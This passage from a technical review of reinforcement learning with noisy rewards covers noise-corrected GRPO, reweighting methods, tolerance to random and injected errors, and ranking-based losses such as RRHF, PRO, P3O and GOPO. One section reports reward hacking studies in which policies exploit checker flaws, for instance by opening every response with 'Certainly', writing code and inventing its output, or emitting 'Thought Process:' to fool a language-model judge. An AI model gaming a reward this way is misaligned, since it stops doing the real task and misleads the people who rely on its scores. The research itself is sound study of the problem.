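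Averaging the rewards before computing the advantages takes less compute, but it can go wrong under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one list names a film that one person out of 40 suggested and the other seven lists score zero, this division gives that film the same advantage as one that all 40 suggested. In an early run on Llama-3.2-3B without controlling list length, training with averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps. When Li and colleagues controlled the length on Qwen3.5-2B, averaged rewards did as well as ReMaRk.

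## 2025 and 2026: injected reward errors and corrections for them

With human preferences, nobody knows the true reward, so it is hard to measure how much a reward error harms the policy. In mathematics and programming, however, a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on code. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They can corrupt any share of the rewards during training and then measure how many problems the policy really solves, so much of the recent evidence on reward errors comes from these two fields.

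These experiments show how a policy gradient responds to errors of a known kind and size, but they cannot show how often raters make mistakes or which mistakes they share. Questions on which people legitimately disagree also have no answer key. Most of the experiments draw a new error for every reward, whereas an ordinary reward model repeats its errors. The experiments closest to RLHF are those in which the checker makes the same mistake whenever a response has a certain feature.

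Real checkers also make mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key says 1/3. This is a false negative, a correct answer that receives no reward. A language model acting as a judge is more prone to false positives, wrong answers that receive a reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors in *Checking the Checkers*. They report that on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, Cai and colleagues measured 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker, compared with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for a language model.

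### What the errors do to the gradient

Let ρ0 be the probability that a wrong answer receives a reward of 1, and ρ1 the probability that a correct answer receives 0. If the true reward r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the observed reward r̃ has the average

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) r*

Suppose that the errors depend on nothing else about the response. Multiplying by the score vector s and averaging over the policy's responses gives

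E[r̃ s] = ρ0 E[s] + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) E[r* s] = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) ∇J

because the mean of s is zero. Without normalisation, then, random errors shrink the expected gradient but do not change its direction. A false-positive rate of 40%, a false-negative rate of 40%, and 20% of each all leave 60% of it. The factor 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 is known as Youden's index, a measure of how well a test separates two groups. At zero the rewards contain no information, and below zero the policy learns to give wrong answers.

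Someone who knows the two rates can undo the shrinkage:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

The average of the corrected reward is exactly r*. With 20% errors in both directions, an observed 1 becomes 1.33 and an observed 0 becomes −0.33. But dividing by 0.6 multiplies the observed reward's variance by 1/0.36, or about 2.78. With 40% errors in both directions, the multiplier is 25.

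When the two error rates are equal, the corrected reward is the true reward plus zero-mean noise drawn anew for each sample, so the formulas from the 1992 analysis apply. In the two-reply example, with rewards of 1 and 0, p = 0.5 and the best baseline, reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes about two samples at a 20% error rate and 24 at 40%.

The correction does not improve this ratio. Subtracting ρ0 has no effect once the method subtracts a group mean, and the division scales signal and noise equally. If the same two rates apply to every prompt, correcting RLOO or Dr. GRPO (GRPO without division by the standard deviation) has the same effect as raising the learning rate and lowering the KL coefficient by the same factor. The correction can do more when the rates differ between prompts and the developer knows them, because it then restores the balance between prompts.

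### Noise-corrected GRPO

In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the correction entirely. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. They estimate it by computing the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that random errors would add.

Their analysis also shows that GRPO can lose more of its gradient than Youden's index implies. The expected gradient shrinks by

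(1 − ρ0 − ρ1) × (standard deviation of true rewards) / (standard deviation of observed rewards)

Suppose the policy solves a problem 2% of the time and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers. The index is 0.95, but the false positives raise the reward's standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.25, so the gradient shrinks to about half its size.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the method with reward models that judge whether an answer is correct. They set aside 20% of the training problems, altered half of the correct answers to make wrong ones, and counted the reward model's mistakes. They then trained on the remaining problems with Dr. GRPO. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems and APPS of programming problems:

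| Task and reward model | ρ0 | ρ1 | Policy | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
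| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.233 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.233 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The largest gains were 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. In the AceMath runs, the correction multiplied every advantage by 1.7, so a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty should give much the same result.

The smaller gains may also be due to chance. In a test with ordinary GRPO, one version corrected the rewards and then divided by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. This gives the same advantages as no correction, yet accuracy was 3.7 points lower with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. The result is evidence that repeated runs of the same method can differ by several points. It is weaker evidence for El Mansouri and colleagues' conclusion that the adjusted standard deviation is necessary.

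The same caution applies to their experiments with injected errors. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 59.8% to 71.0%, although training with perfect rewards reached only 65.7%. A correction can at best restore the noiseless gradient on average, so the extra 5.3 points must have another cause, such as chance or the regularising effect that El Mansouri and colleagues suggest.

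The correction also treats a false positive as equally likely for every wrong answer, but a reward model's mistakes are not random, and it may accept one kind of wrong answer every time. The altered answers used to estimate the error rates may differ from the mistakes the policy makes.

### Reweighting and filtering

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. Their backward correction uses the unbiased reward above and needs both error rates. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. For plain REINFORCE, weights of ρ1 for an accepted answer and ρ1 − 1 for a rejected one would do this. The average weight of a correct answer is then

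(1 − ρ1) ρ1 + ρ1 (ρ1 − 1) = 0

and that of a wrong answer is −(1 − ρ0 − ρ1). The expected update makes wrong answers less likely, which is the right direction whatever ρ0 is.

Cai and colleagues estimate ρ1 during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi put the share at about 10%. When Cai and colleagues injected false negatives that depended on an answer's format, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real checkers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The forward correction also stayed stable under heavier noise than the backward one.

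Other methods give less weight to groups in which errors are likely to dominate. MaxRL instead favours rare successes, even more strongly than GRPO does. It weights them by the ratio of failures to successes, which is 7 for a lone success in a group of eight. Budianu and Bejar point out in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* that one mislabelled success on a hard problem therefore gets the largest possible weight.

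Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, introduced S-GRPO to reduce this effect. They are concerned with answers that are correct despite faulty reasoning, or wrong despite mostly sound reasoning, and they model both as random flips with the same probability ρ. If m is the group's mean reward, their estimate of the true success rate is

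t = (m − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ), limited to the range from 0 to 1

S-GRPO multiplies GRPO's advantages by

w = (1 − 2ρ) √(t(1 − t)) / √(m(1 − m))

This weight minimises the expected squared difference between the weighted advantage and the one that the true rewards would give. For groups of eight it is:

| Successes | Weight, ρ = 0.10 | Weight, ρ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
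| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

At ρ = 0.15, eight wrong answers would produce 1.2 false successes on average, so S-GRPO ignores a group with only one success. This removes many false successes, but it also stops the policy from learning when the only success is real. This most affects the hardest problems that the policy can solve at all.

Shen and colleagues trained on 8,500 mathematics problems and flipped some of the rewards. At a 10% flip rate, GRPO learned much more slowly than S-GRPO. At 20%, GRPO did not learn meaningfully in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO continued to improve. Without injected flips, S-GRPO raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 51.5% to 56.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 46.3% to 49.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 8.3% to 9.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. These figures average the three best checkpoints of each run, so small differences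 are less reliable.

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) argue in *VRPO* that a strong value function can also filter out noise from unstable rewards and produce more reliable advantages. They train the value function with additional losses based on a frozen language model's entropy and perplexity, two measures of how uncertain that model is about the text. They also add an information bottleneck, which limits how much the value function can retain about a response, pushing it to keep only what helps predict the reward. VRPO consistently outperformed PPO and GRPO on dialogue, mathematics and science questions, with both rule-based and learned rewards.

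VRPO's value function, like PPO's, can average out independent noise in the reward, but not systematic errors. If a reward model always scores long answers too high, a value function trained on its scores will learn to predict higher rewards for long answers.

### How much noise training tolerates

Some researchers have found far more tolerance of reward errors than Shen and colleagues did. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and inverted every reward for a share of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when rewards were inverted for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50%, where Youden's index is zero, the model did not learn.

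Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory of why so much noise might be harmless. If a policy solves a problem with probability a, they show that under GRPO and with small steps,

rate of change of a = η × (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) / (standard deviation of observed rewards) × a²(1 − a)²

where η is the learning rate. This is for one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer. One factor of a(1 − a) comes from the gradient, and the other converts a change in the logit into a change in probability. As long as Youden's index is positive, accuracy keeps rising towards 100%, however noisy the rewards are. Noise changes the rate of learning but not its "fate".

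They tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps with groups of eight and no KL penalty:

| Youden's index | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% |
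| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results confirm that the policy improves clearly when the index is positive and collapses when it is negative. Training ended while the noisy runs were still behind, so the results do not show that these runs eventually catch up.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same index. Rad and colleagues connect this with their prediction for late in training, but they predicted the opposite, that learning should be faster when there are no false negatives. Their main formula explains the result better. At 13% accuracy, observed rewards have a standard deviation of 0.19 with 70% false negatives and 0.44 with 70% false positives. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so the policy should learn 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives. Above 50% accuracy, it would learn faster with the false positives.

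The theory's conclusion changes when training includes a KL penalty. Rad et al. and El Mansouri et al. both prove that random errors then lower the final accuracy because they act like a stronger penalty, as flipped preference labels do. For example, if a policy trained without GRPO's division starts at 10% accuracy and β = 0.2, the closed form for the best policy gives a final accuracy of 94% with perfect rewards and 69% with 20% errors in both directions. Longer training does not help, but lowering β to 0.12 restores the 94%.

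*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the accuracy gap caused by reward errors. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, with injected errors and different numbers of responses per prompt. The gap persisted even with many more responses, which is evidence against the idea that more computation can always make up for bad rewards. However, more responses per prompt only reduce variance. If errors have shrunk the expected gradient, compensating for that would take more steps or larger ones.

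The effect of reward errors also depends on whether researchers inject them into whole groups or individual rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained models to write code. According to Gupta and Joshi, inverting all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while inverting 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO gives a group no gradient when all its rewards are equal, so inverting a group of eight failures does no harm. Flipping 10% of individual rewards, however, puts at least one false success into 57% of such groups, and flipping 20% does so in 83%. This may be why Lv and colleagues, who inverted all the rewards for a question, found much more tolerance than Shen and colleagues, who flipped individual rewards. Shen and colleagues also report only 100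 steps, which is too few to distinguish slow learning from none.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that the effect of a wrong answer key depends on whether the policy can produce a matching response. If the key is 7,391 and the policy never gives that answer, every response fails and GRPO learns nothing from the problem. If the key contains a mistake that the policy often makes, training reinforces the mistake. "50% noise" can therefore mean that half the problems are useless, that half the problems reinforce errors, or that the rewards contain no information.

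Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that the many correct labels in some apparently noisy datasets misled earlier researchers into thinking that models can learn from entirely wrong data. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang built a set of labels meant to be wrong from a model's answers marked incorrect, 16.4% were correct. With truly wrong labels of this kind, the average drop in score across five benchmarks grew from 1.5 points at 10% noise to 9.8 points at 100%. A forward correction did not help, even with the true error rates, because these errors depended on the question.

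The base model can matter as much as the error rate. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were inverted, while Qwen2.5-7B learned well with 40% inverted. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments on harder mathematics problems, a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 40% lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B's by 27 points. Neither family is consistently more tolerant, and Youden's index alone cannot explain such differences. The evidence is also skewed toward Qwen, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

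Clipping probably explains a smaller part of the disagreement. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, it makes almost no difference when steps are small. El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping in their main experiments. In a short test, adding it raised the accuracy of uncorrected training with noisy rewards by about 6 points. Their largest loss from injected errors was 30.7 points, so the lack of clipping is unlikely to account for all of it.

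### Improvement from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Youden's index is zero for random rewards, so the expected gradient without clipping is also zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME.

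*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 before clipping takes effect, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Random updates might therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of code, which works well for these problems.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

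Neither explanation seems complete. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated an upper limit on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too small to act as a useful learning signal. They found that clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but that this alone does not make it more accurate. They also saw gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which they attribute to the models' strength, because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers that can receive a reward by chance. But they cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards do not reliably help and can hurt.

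Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated problems, so memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general pre-training and one from shortly after it had started on more selected data. Both learned from identical responses with identical random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination:

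| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Accuracy of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same responses, so their quality cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that this checkpoint had unused abilities that random updates sometimes brought out. In another test, they replaced the text of every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

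The gap between the average and the best run is consistent with a random walk, like the one Williams described for REINFORCE without a baseline. The gradient's variance moves each run in a different direction, and a few runs end up, by chance, making better use of the model's existing knowledge. Identifying the run that reached 80% still requires correct answers. A policy that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so undirected drift can raise the average.

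Accuracy gains from random rewards are therefore poor evidence that training tolerates bad feedback. Some models can gain accuracy without learning anything from the reward, and a run with random rewards measures how much, so it is a useful comparison for any experiment on noise. Training with shuffled ratings served the same purpose in machine translation.

### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

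Random errors give a policy nothing to aim for, since no response is more likely than another to benefit from them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared them with errors that depend on what a response contains. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums of decimal numbers, with four responses per problem, and then measured the percentage of new sums that each model got right:

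| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
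| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the sums at the same sampling temperature. Random errors mostly slowed the models' learning. Systematic false negatives did too, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. When it rejected all correct answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

Systematic false positives were much worse. A model that starts every response with "Certainly" always receives the full reward, so the reward can no longer improve its arithmetic. When the rewarded word was "python", the models wrote code and then made up its output, so the reward reinforced responses that were nearly always wrong.

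Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. The outcome depended largely on how often the model initially used the phrase and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average by the true reward. Training collapsed when a common phrase went with worse responses. For example, rewarding "reason step by" made the model repeat its instructions endlessly, and its true reward fell to 0.02. With "to the result", which went with better responses, the true reward ended at 0.68. "Let me verify" was rarer and went with worse responses, so the model stopped using it and reached a true reward of 0.89.

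The initial error rate did not predict these results. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse. Youden's index can also be close to 1 at the start of a run that later collapses, because it reflects only the errors that the policy triggers at that point.

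Models exploit a trigger less when it does not always work. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit it. A correct answer always earns a reward, so once a policy can solve most of the sums, trying to solve them earns more on average than using a trigger that works half the time.

Errors in real checkers can have the same effect. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a language model that often accepted empty phrases. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment in the survey, false positives from incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward by about 8 points. Accuracy on new problems did not fall, however, because the policy did not learn to exploit the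 gaps in the tests.

A reward model that adds points for a flattering opening is closer to the "Certainly" checker than to one with random errors, so studies of random flips probably make RLHF look more robust than it is. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker at every tenth step restored most of the learning in the "Certainly" runs. Preventing collapse in the "python" runs required a perfect checker at every second step, and in most cases the models kept using the trigger words. RLHF has no perfect checker, and occasional human ratings could help in a similar way only for errors that the raters do not share with the reward model.

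## 2023 to 2026: using rankings in place of reward sizes

A checker's reward of 1 or 0 has a definite meaning, but the size of a learned reward is much less certain, because preference labels record only which response a rater preferred. If 20 raters compare two responses and all choose the same one, the gap between the two rewards could plausibly be 2.9 points, which predicts 95% agreement under the Bradley-Terry model, or 4.6 points, which predicts 99%. An infinite gap would fit the labels best. Many pairs have only one label, so the size of a large gap depends heavily on how long the developers train the reward model and how it generalises from other pairs.

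The order of two responses is easier to learn than the size of their rewards. It is also unaffected by any distortion that changes scores without reordering them, such as harsh or lenient rating, or a reward model that compresses its scores into a narrow range. Several groups have therefore built training methods that rely on this order or on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

### Ranking losses and a pairwise gradient

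Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, start with several responses to the same prompt, which can come from the policy, from other models or from people. A reward model or a rater ranks them. The policy's own score for response i is pᵢ, its average log-probability per token, and training minimises

Σ max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ) − log π(best response)

where the sum runs over all pairs in which response j has the higher reward. If the policy gives the better of two replies an average log-probability of −1.2 and the worse one −0.9, that pair adds 0.3 to the loss. Training raises the first and lowers the second until they are equal, and then the pair has no further effect. The size of the reward gap never enters.

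RRHF is a ranking loss, not a policy gradient. It adjusts the probabilities of a given set of responses, usually collected before training starts. On Anthropic's HH dialogues with Alpaca-7B, it reached the same average reward as PPO (−1.03), and −0.96 with a different way of sampling the responses. Human evaluators preferred RRHF in 27 cases and PPO in 25, with 48 ties.

Ranking errors should affect the two terms of the loss differently. In the first term, a wrongly ordered pair has no effect once the two probabilities are equal, which limits the damage. The second term trains on the top-ranked response, as RAFT does, so it should share RAFT's weakness when noise ranks the wrong response first.

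PRO, from Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, is also a ranking loss. For n responses in order from best to worst, it minimises

−Σ log [exp(pₖ) / (exp(pₖ) + exp(pₖ₊₁) + … + exp(pₙ))], summed over k = 1 to n − 1

plus a term for imitating the best response. The best response first competes with all the others. It then drops out, the second-best competes with the rest, and so on. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's own scores in place of rewards.

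The PRO paper notes that using order alone penalizes a slightly worse response as much as a much worse one. It brings reward sizes back by multiplying the policy's score for each lower-ranked response by the reward gap between that response and the higher-ranked one it is compared with. If three responses have rewards of 4.0, 1.1 and 1.0, the multiplier for the third is 3.0 when it is compared with the first and 0.1 when it is compared with the second. This clearly improved results without the imitation term and helped somewhat with it.

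PRO's advantage over other methods depended on which responses it ranked. With LLaMA-7B and the two responses in each HH example, PRO reached an average reward of 55.4, compared with 52.8 for DPO and 48.8 for plain fine-tuning. With a third response added from ChatGPT, PRO scored 68.0 and DPO 64.1. When the third response came from the weaker Alpaca model instead, DPO scored slightly higher than PRO, at 59.3 to 58.7. *ROPO* states that ranking-based methods in general rely heavily on high-quality preference data.

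P3O, by contrast, is a policy gradient. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, sample two responses from the policy and use the difference between their rewards:

ĝ = ½ (r₁ − r₂)(s₁ − s₂)

P3O starts from the same gradient estimate that RLOO gives with two responses, so rating noise affects both estimates equally. It then adds probability ratios and clipping similar to PPO's.

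P3O is meant to remove the effect of a learned reward's arbitrary zero point. PPO's value function has to learn that zero point for each prompt, so two reward models that imply identical preferences can produce different PPO updates. P3O uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the zero point cancels. The update still depends on the size of that difference, so a difference of 3 points has 30 times the weight of a difference of 0.1.

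On the HH dialogues, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons. Wu and colleagues also ran DPO on new responses, with preferences taken from the reward model. DPO ended with a slightly higher average reward than P3O but moved further from the starting model, and GPT-4 preferred it to P3O in 45.4% of comparisons. Using reward differences therefore did not visibly worsen P3O's results here, though the two methods differ in other ways.

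### From ranks to advantages

GOPO (Group Ordinal Policy Optimization) puts ranks directly into a policy gradient. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep the rest of GRPO and replace its advantage with

Aᵢ = 2 − 4 (rankᵢ − 1) / (k − 1)

where the response with the highest reward has rank 1. The best response always has an advantage of 2, the worst has −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. Suppose four replies have rewards of 4.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9:

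| Reward | RLOO | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 1.1 | −0.87 | −0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | −1.13 | −0.65 | −2.00 |

Under GRPO, the high score makes the other three replies look almost the same, with a difference of only 0.15 between the second and the last. Under GOPO that difference is 2.67, and it would stay 2.67 even if the top score were 40.

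If the 4.0 is a scoring error, GOPO preserves the reward model's information about the other replies. It does not protect against the error, because the wrongly scored reply still has the highest advantage. That advantage is larger than GRPO's in a group of four, but in a group of eight, GOPO's limit of 2 is lower than GRPO's limit of 2.65.

If the 4.0 is correct, the ranks are misleading. The reply with a reward of 1.1 is well below the group's mean of 1.75, yet GOPO makes it more likely. It also treats the gap between 4.0 and 1.1 the same as the gap between 1.1 and 1.0.

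GOPO therefore pursues a different goal from RLOO. Write w(y) for the probability that response y outscores another response from the same policy. The number of responses ranked above y averages (k − 1)(1 − w(y)), so its average advantage is

2 − 4 (1 − w(y)) = 4 w(y) − 2

for any group size. RLOO favours responses by how much reward they earn, while GOPO favours them by how often they win. Suppose a bold style of reply scores 4.0 a quarter of the time and 1.0 otherwise, and a cautious style always scores 1.1. The bold style has the higher average, 1.75 against 1.10, but the cautious style wins 75% of the comparisons between them. RLOO would move the policy towards the bold style and GOPO towards the cautious one. GOPO's choice is better if the scores of 4.0 are errors, and worse if they are real.

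### Near-ties and rating noise

If each of the four ratings contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise in the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.71. The replies worth 1.1 and 1.0 therefore come out in the wrong order about 44% of the time, while the reply worth 4.0 almost always ranks first.

Averaged over this noise, GOPO's advantages are 2.00, −0.44, −0.67 and −0.89. The gap between the second and third replies shrinks from 1.33 to 0.22, but in every group the three close replies still receive 0.67, −0.67 and −2.00 in a nearly random order. Compared with GRPO, GOPO makes the average difference between the replies worth 1.1 and 1.0 about 3 times as large and the noise in that difference about 3.5 times as large, so the near-tie has more influence but is no easier to judge.

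The information lost by using ranks depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise is normal and large compared with the true differences, a standard result on rank tests gives the share of information that ranks keep, relative to raw reward differences within a group:

3k / (π(k + 1))

The share is 64% for pairs, 76% for groups of four and 85% for groups of eight. With eight responses, GOPO would need about 18% more ratings than RLOO to measure a small difference equally well. For Laplace noise, which produces extreme errors more often, the share is 1.5k / (k + 1). This is 133% for groups of eight, so GOPO would need 25% fewer ratings than RLOO.

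Systematic errors in the reward model can also reorder near-ties. If an error of 0.15 raises the score of the reply worth 1.0 to 1.15, that reply moves from third place to second. Its advantage rises by 1.33 under GOPO, compared with 0.15 under RLOO and 0.08 under GRPO. A small preference for long replies has the same effect whenever two replies are otherwise close. Using ranks cannot remove a bias that changes the order, and it can amplify a bias that would otherwise have had little effect.

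GOPO also has GRPO's difficulty with prompts whose responses are all equally good, because it always assigns advantages of 2 and −2 to the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

### Results against GRPO

Choi and colleagues argue for using ranks because reward models are better at ordering responses by preference than at measuring their absolute quality. They expect ranks to make training faster and more stable. They also prove an upper bound on the norm of GOPO's gradient that does not depend on group size, whereas their bound for GRPO grows slowly as groups get larger.

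The theorem does not show that GOPO is more robust than GRPO, because its limit for GRPO is too loose. If each response's vector has length at most C before it is multiplied by the advantage, the gradient's length is at most C times the average absolute advantage. GRPO's squared advantages average 1, so its absolute advantages average at most 1 and its gradient is never longer than C, whatever the group size. GOPO's absolute advantages average 1.33 in groups of four and 1.14 in groups of eight, so the same reasoning gives it higher limits of 1.33C and 1.14C.

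The experiments are better evidence. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on Reddit summaries (TL;DR), general chat (UltraChat) and instruction following. Each step used 128 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The reward model was Skywork (based on Qwen3-8B), except for the smallest policy on UltraChat, which used QRM (based on Llama-8B). GPT-5 compared responses from the two methods after equal numbers of steps. It judged five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the majority decided the winner.

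The table summarises GOPO's win rates against GRPO, averaged over three sampling temperatures. A rate of 50% would mean that the methods are equal.

| Policy and task | Average over training | Lowest to highest | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, TL;DR | 55% | 51–62% | 56% |
| 4B, TL;DR | 53% | 46–60% | 51% |
| 8B, TL;DR | 57% | 52–61% | 56% |
| 1.7B, UltraChat | 51% | 47–57% | 52% |
| 4B, UltraChat | 53% | 47–60% | 54% |
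| 8B, UltraChat | 53% | 46–59% | 57% |

GOPO is ahead on average in all six cases, though often by a small margin. It lost 22 of the 168 individual comparisons, so Choi and colleagues' claim that it is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops is too strong.

The individual win rates are also uncertain. If each came from 500 prompts, sampling error alone would be about 2 percentage points. On UltraChat, the 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate at a temperature of 0.5 rose from 46% to 56% in 25 steps. Choi and colleagues calculated confidence intervals at that temperature from repeated generations, which do not capture variation between training runs. The consistent lead on TL;DR with the smallest and largest policies is therefore more convincing than any single figure.

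Much of GOPO's benefit may be faster training. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps, and at that point its win rate against the final GRPO policy was between 50% and 53%. With the 4-billion-parameter policy on TL;DR, GOPO won 56% of comparisons over the first four checkpoints and 50% over the last three. On instruction following, GOPO also reached higher benchmark scores at earlier checkpoints.

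Some of this speed may come from larger updates. GOPO's squared advantages average

4(k + 1) / (3(k − 1))

compared with 1 for GRPO. In groups of eight this is 1.71, so a typical advantage is about 1.31 times as large. With plain gradient descent, this would be like a 31% higher learning rate. An optimiser such as Adam cancels most of a common factor, but the KL penalty would still weigh less in comparison with the reward. Choi and colleagues did find that GOPO moved away from the starting model faster. Running GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.31, or comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, would help separate the effect of ranks from the effect of size.

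The experiments added no noise to the rewards, so the results are consistent with ranks being more robust than reward sizes to a reward model's errors, but do not measure that robustness.

### When the ranking is wrong

Ranks help only if the order is mostly right. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, studied this in machine translation, where the candidates in a group often differ in small details. They describe two ways a language model fails when it scores one translation at a time. It can rank a fluent mistranslation above a correct translation, or it can give several translations of different quality the same top score, which can leave GRPO with no learning signal.

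Their alternative is a judge that reads all the translations together, compares them in writing, ranks them and then assigns scores that follow the ranking. GRRM is a 7-billion-parameter judge of this kind. Yang and colleagues trained it first on examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro and then with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for the share of pairs it ordered correctly.

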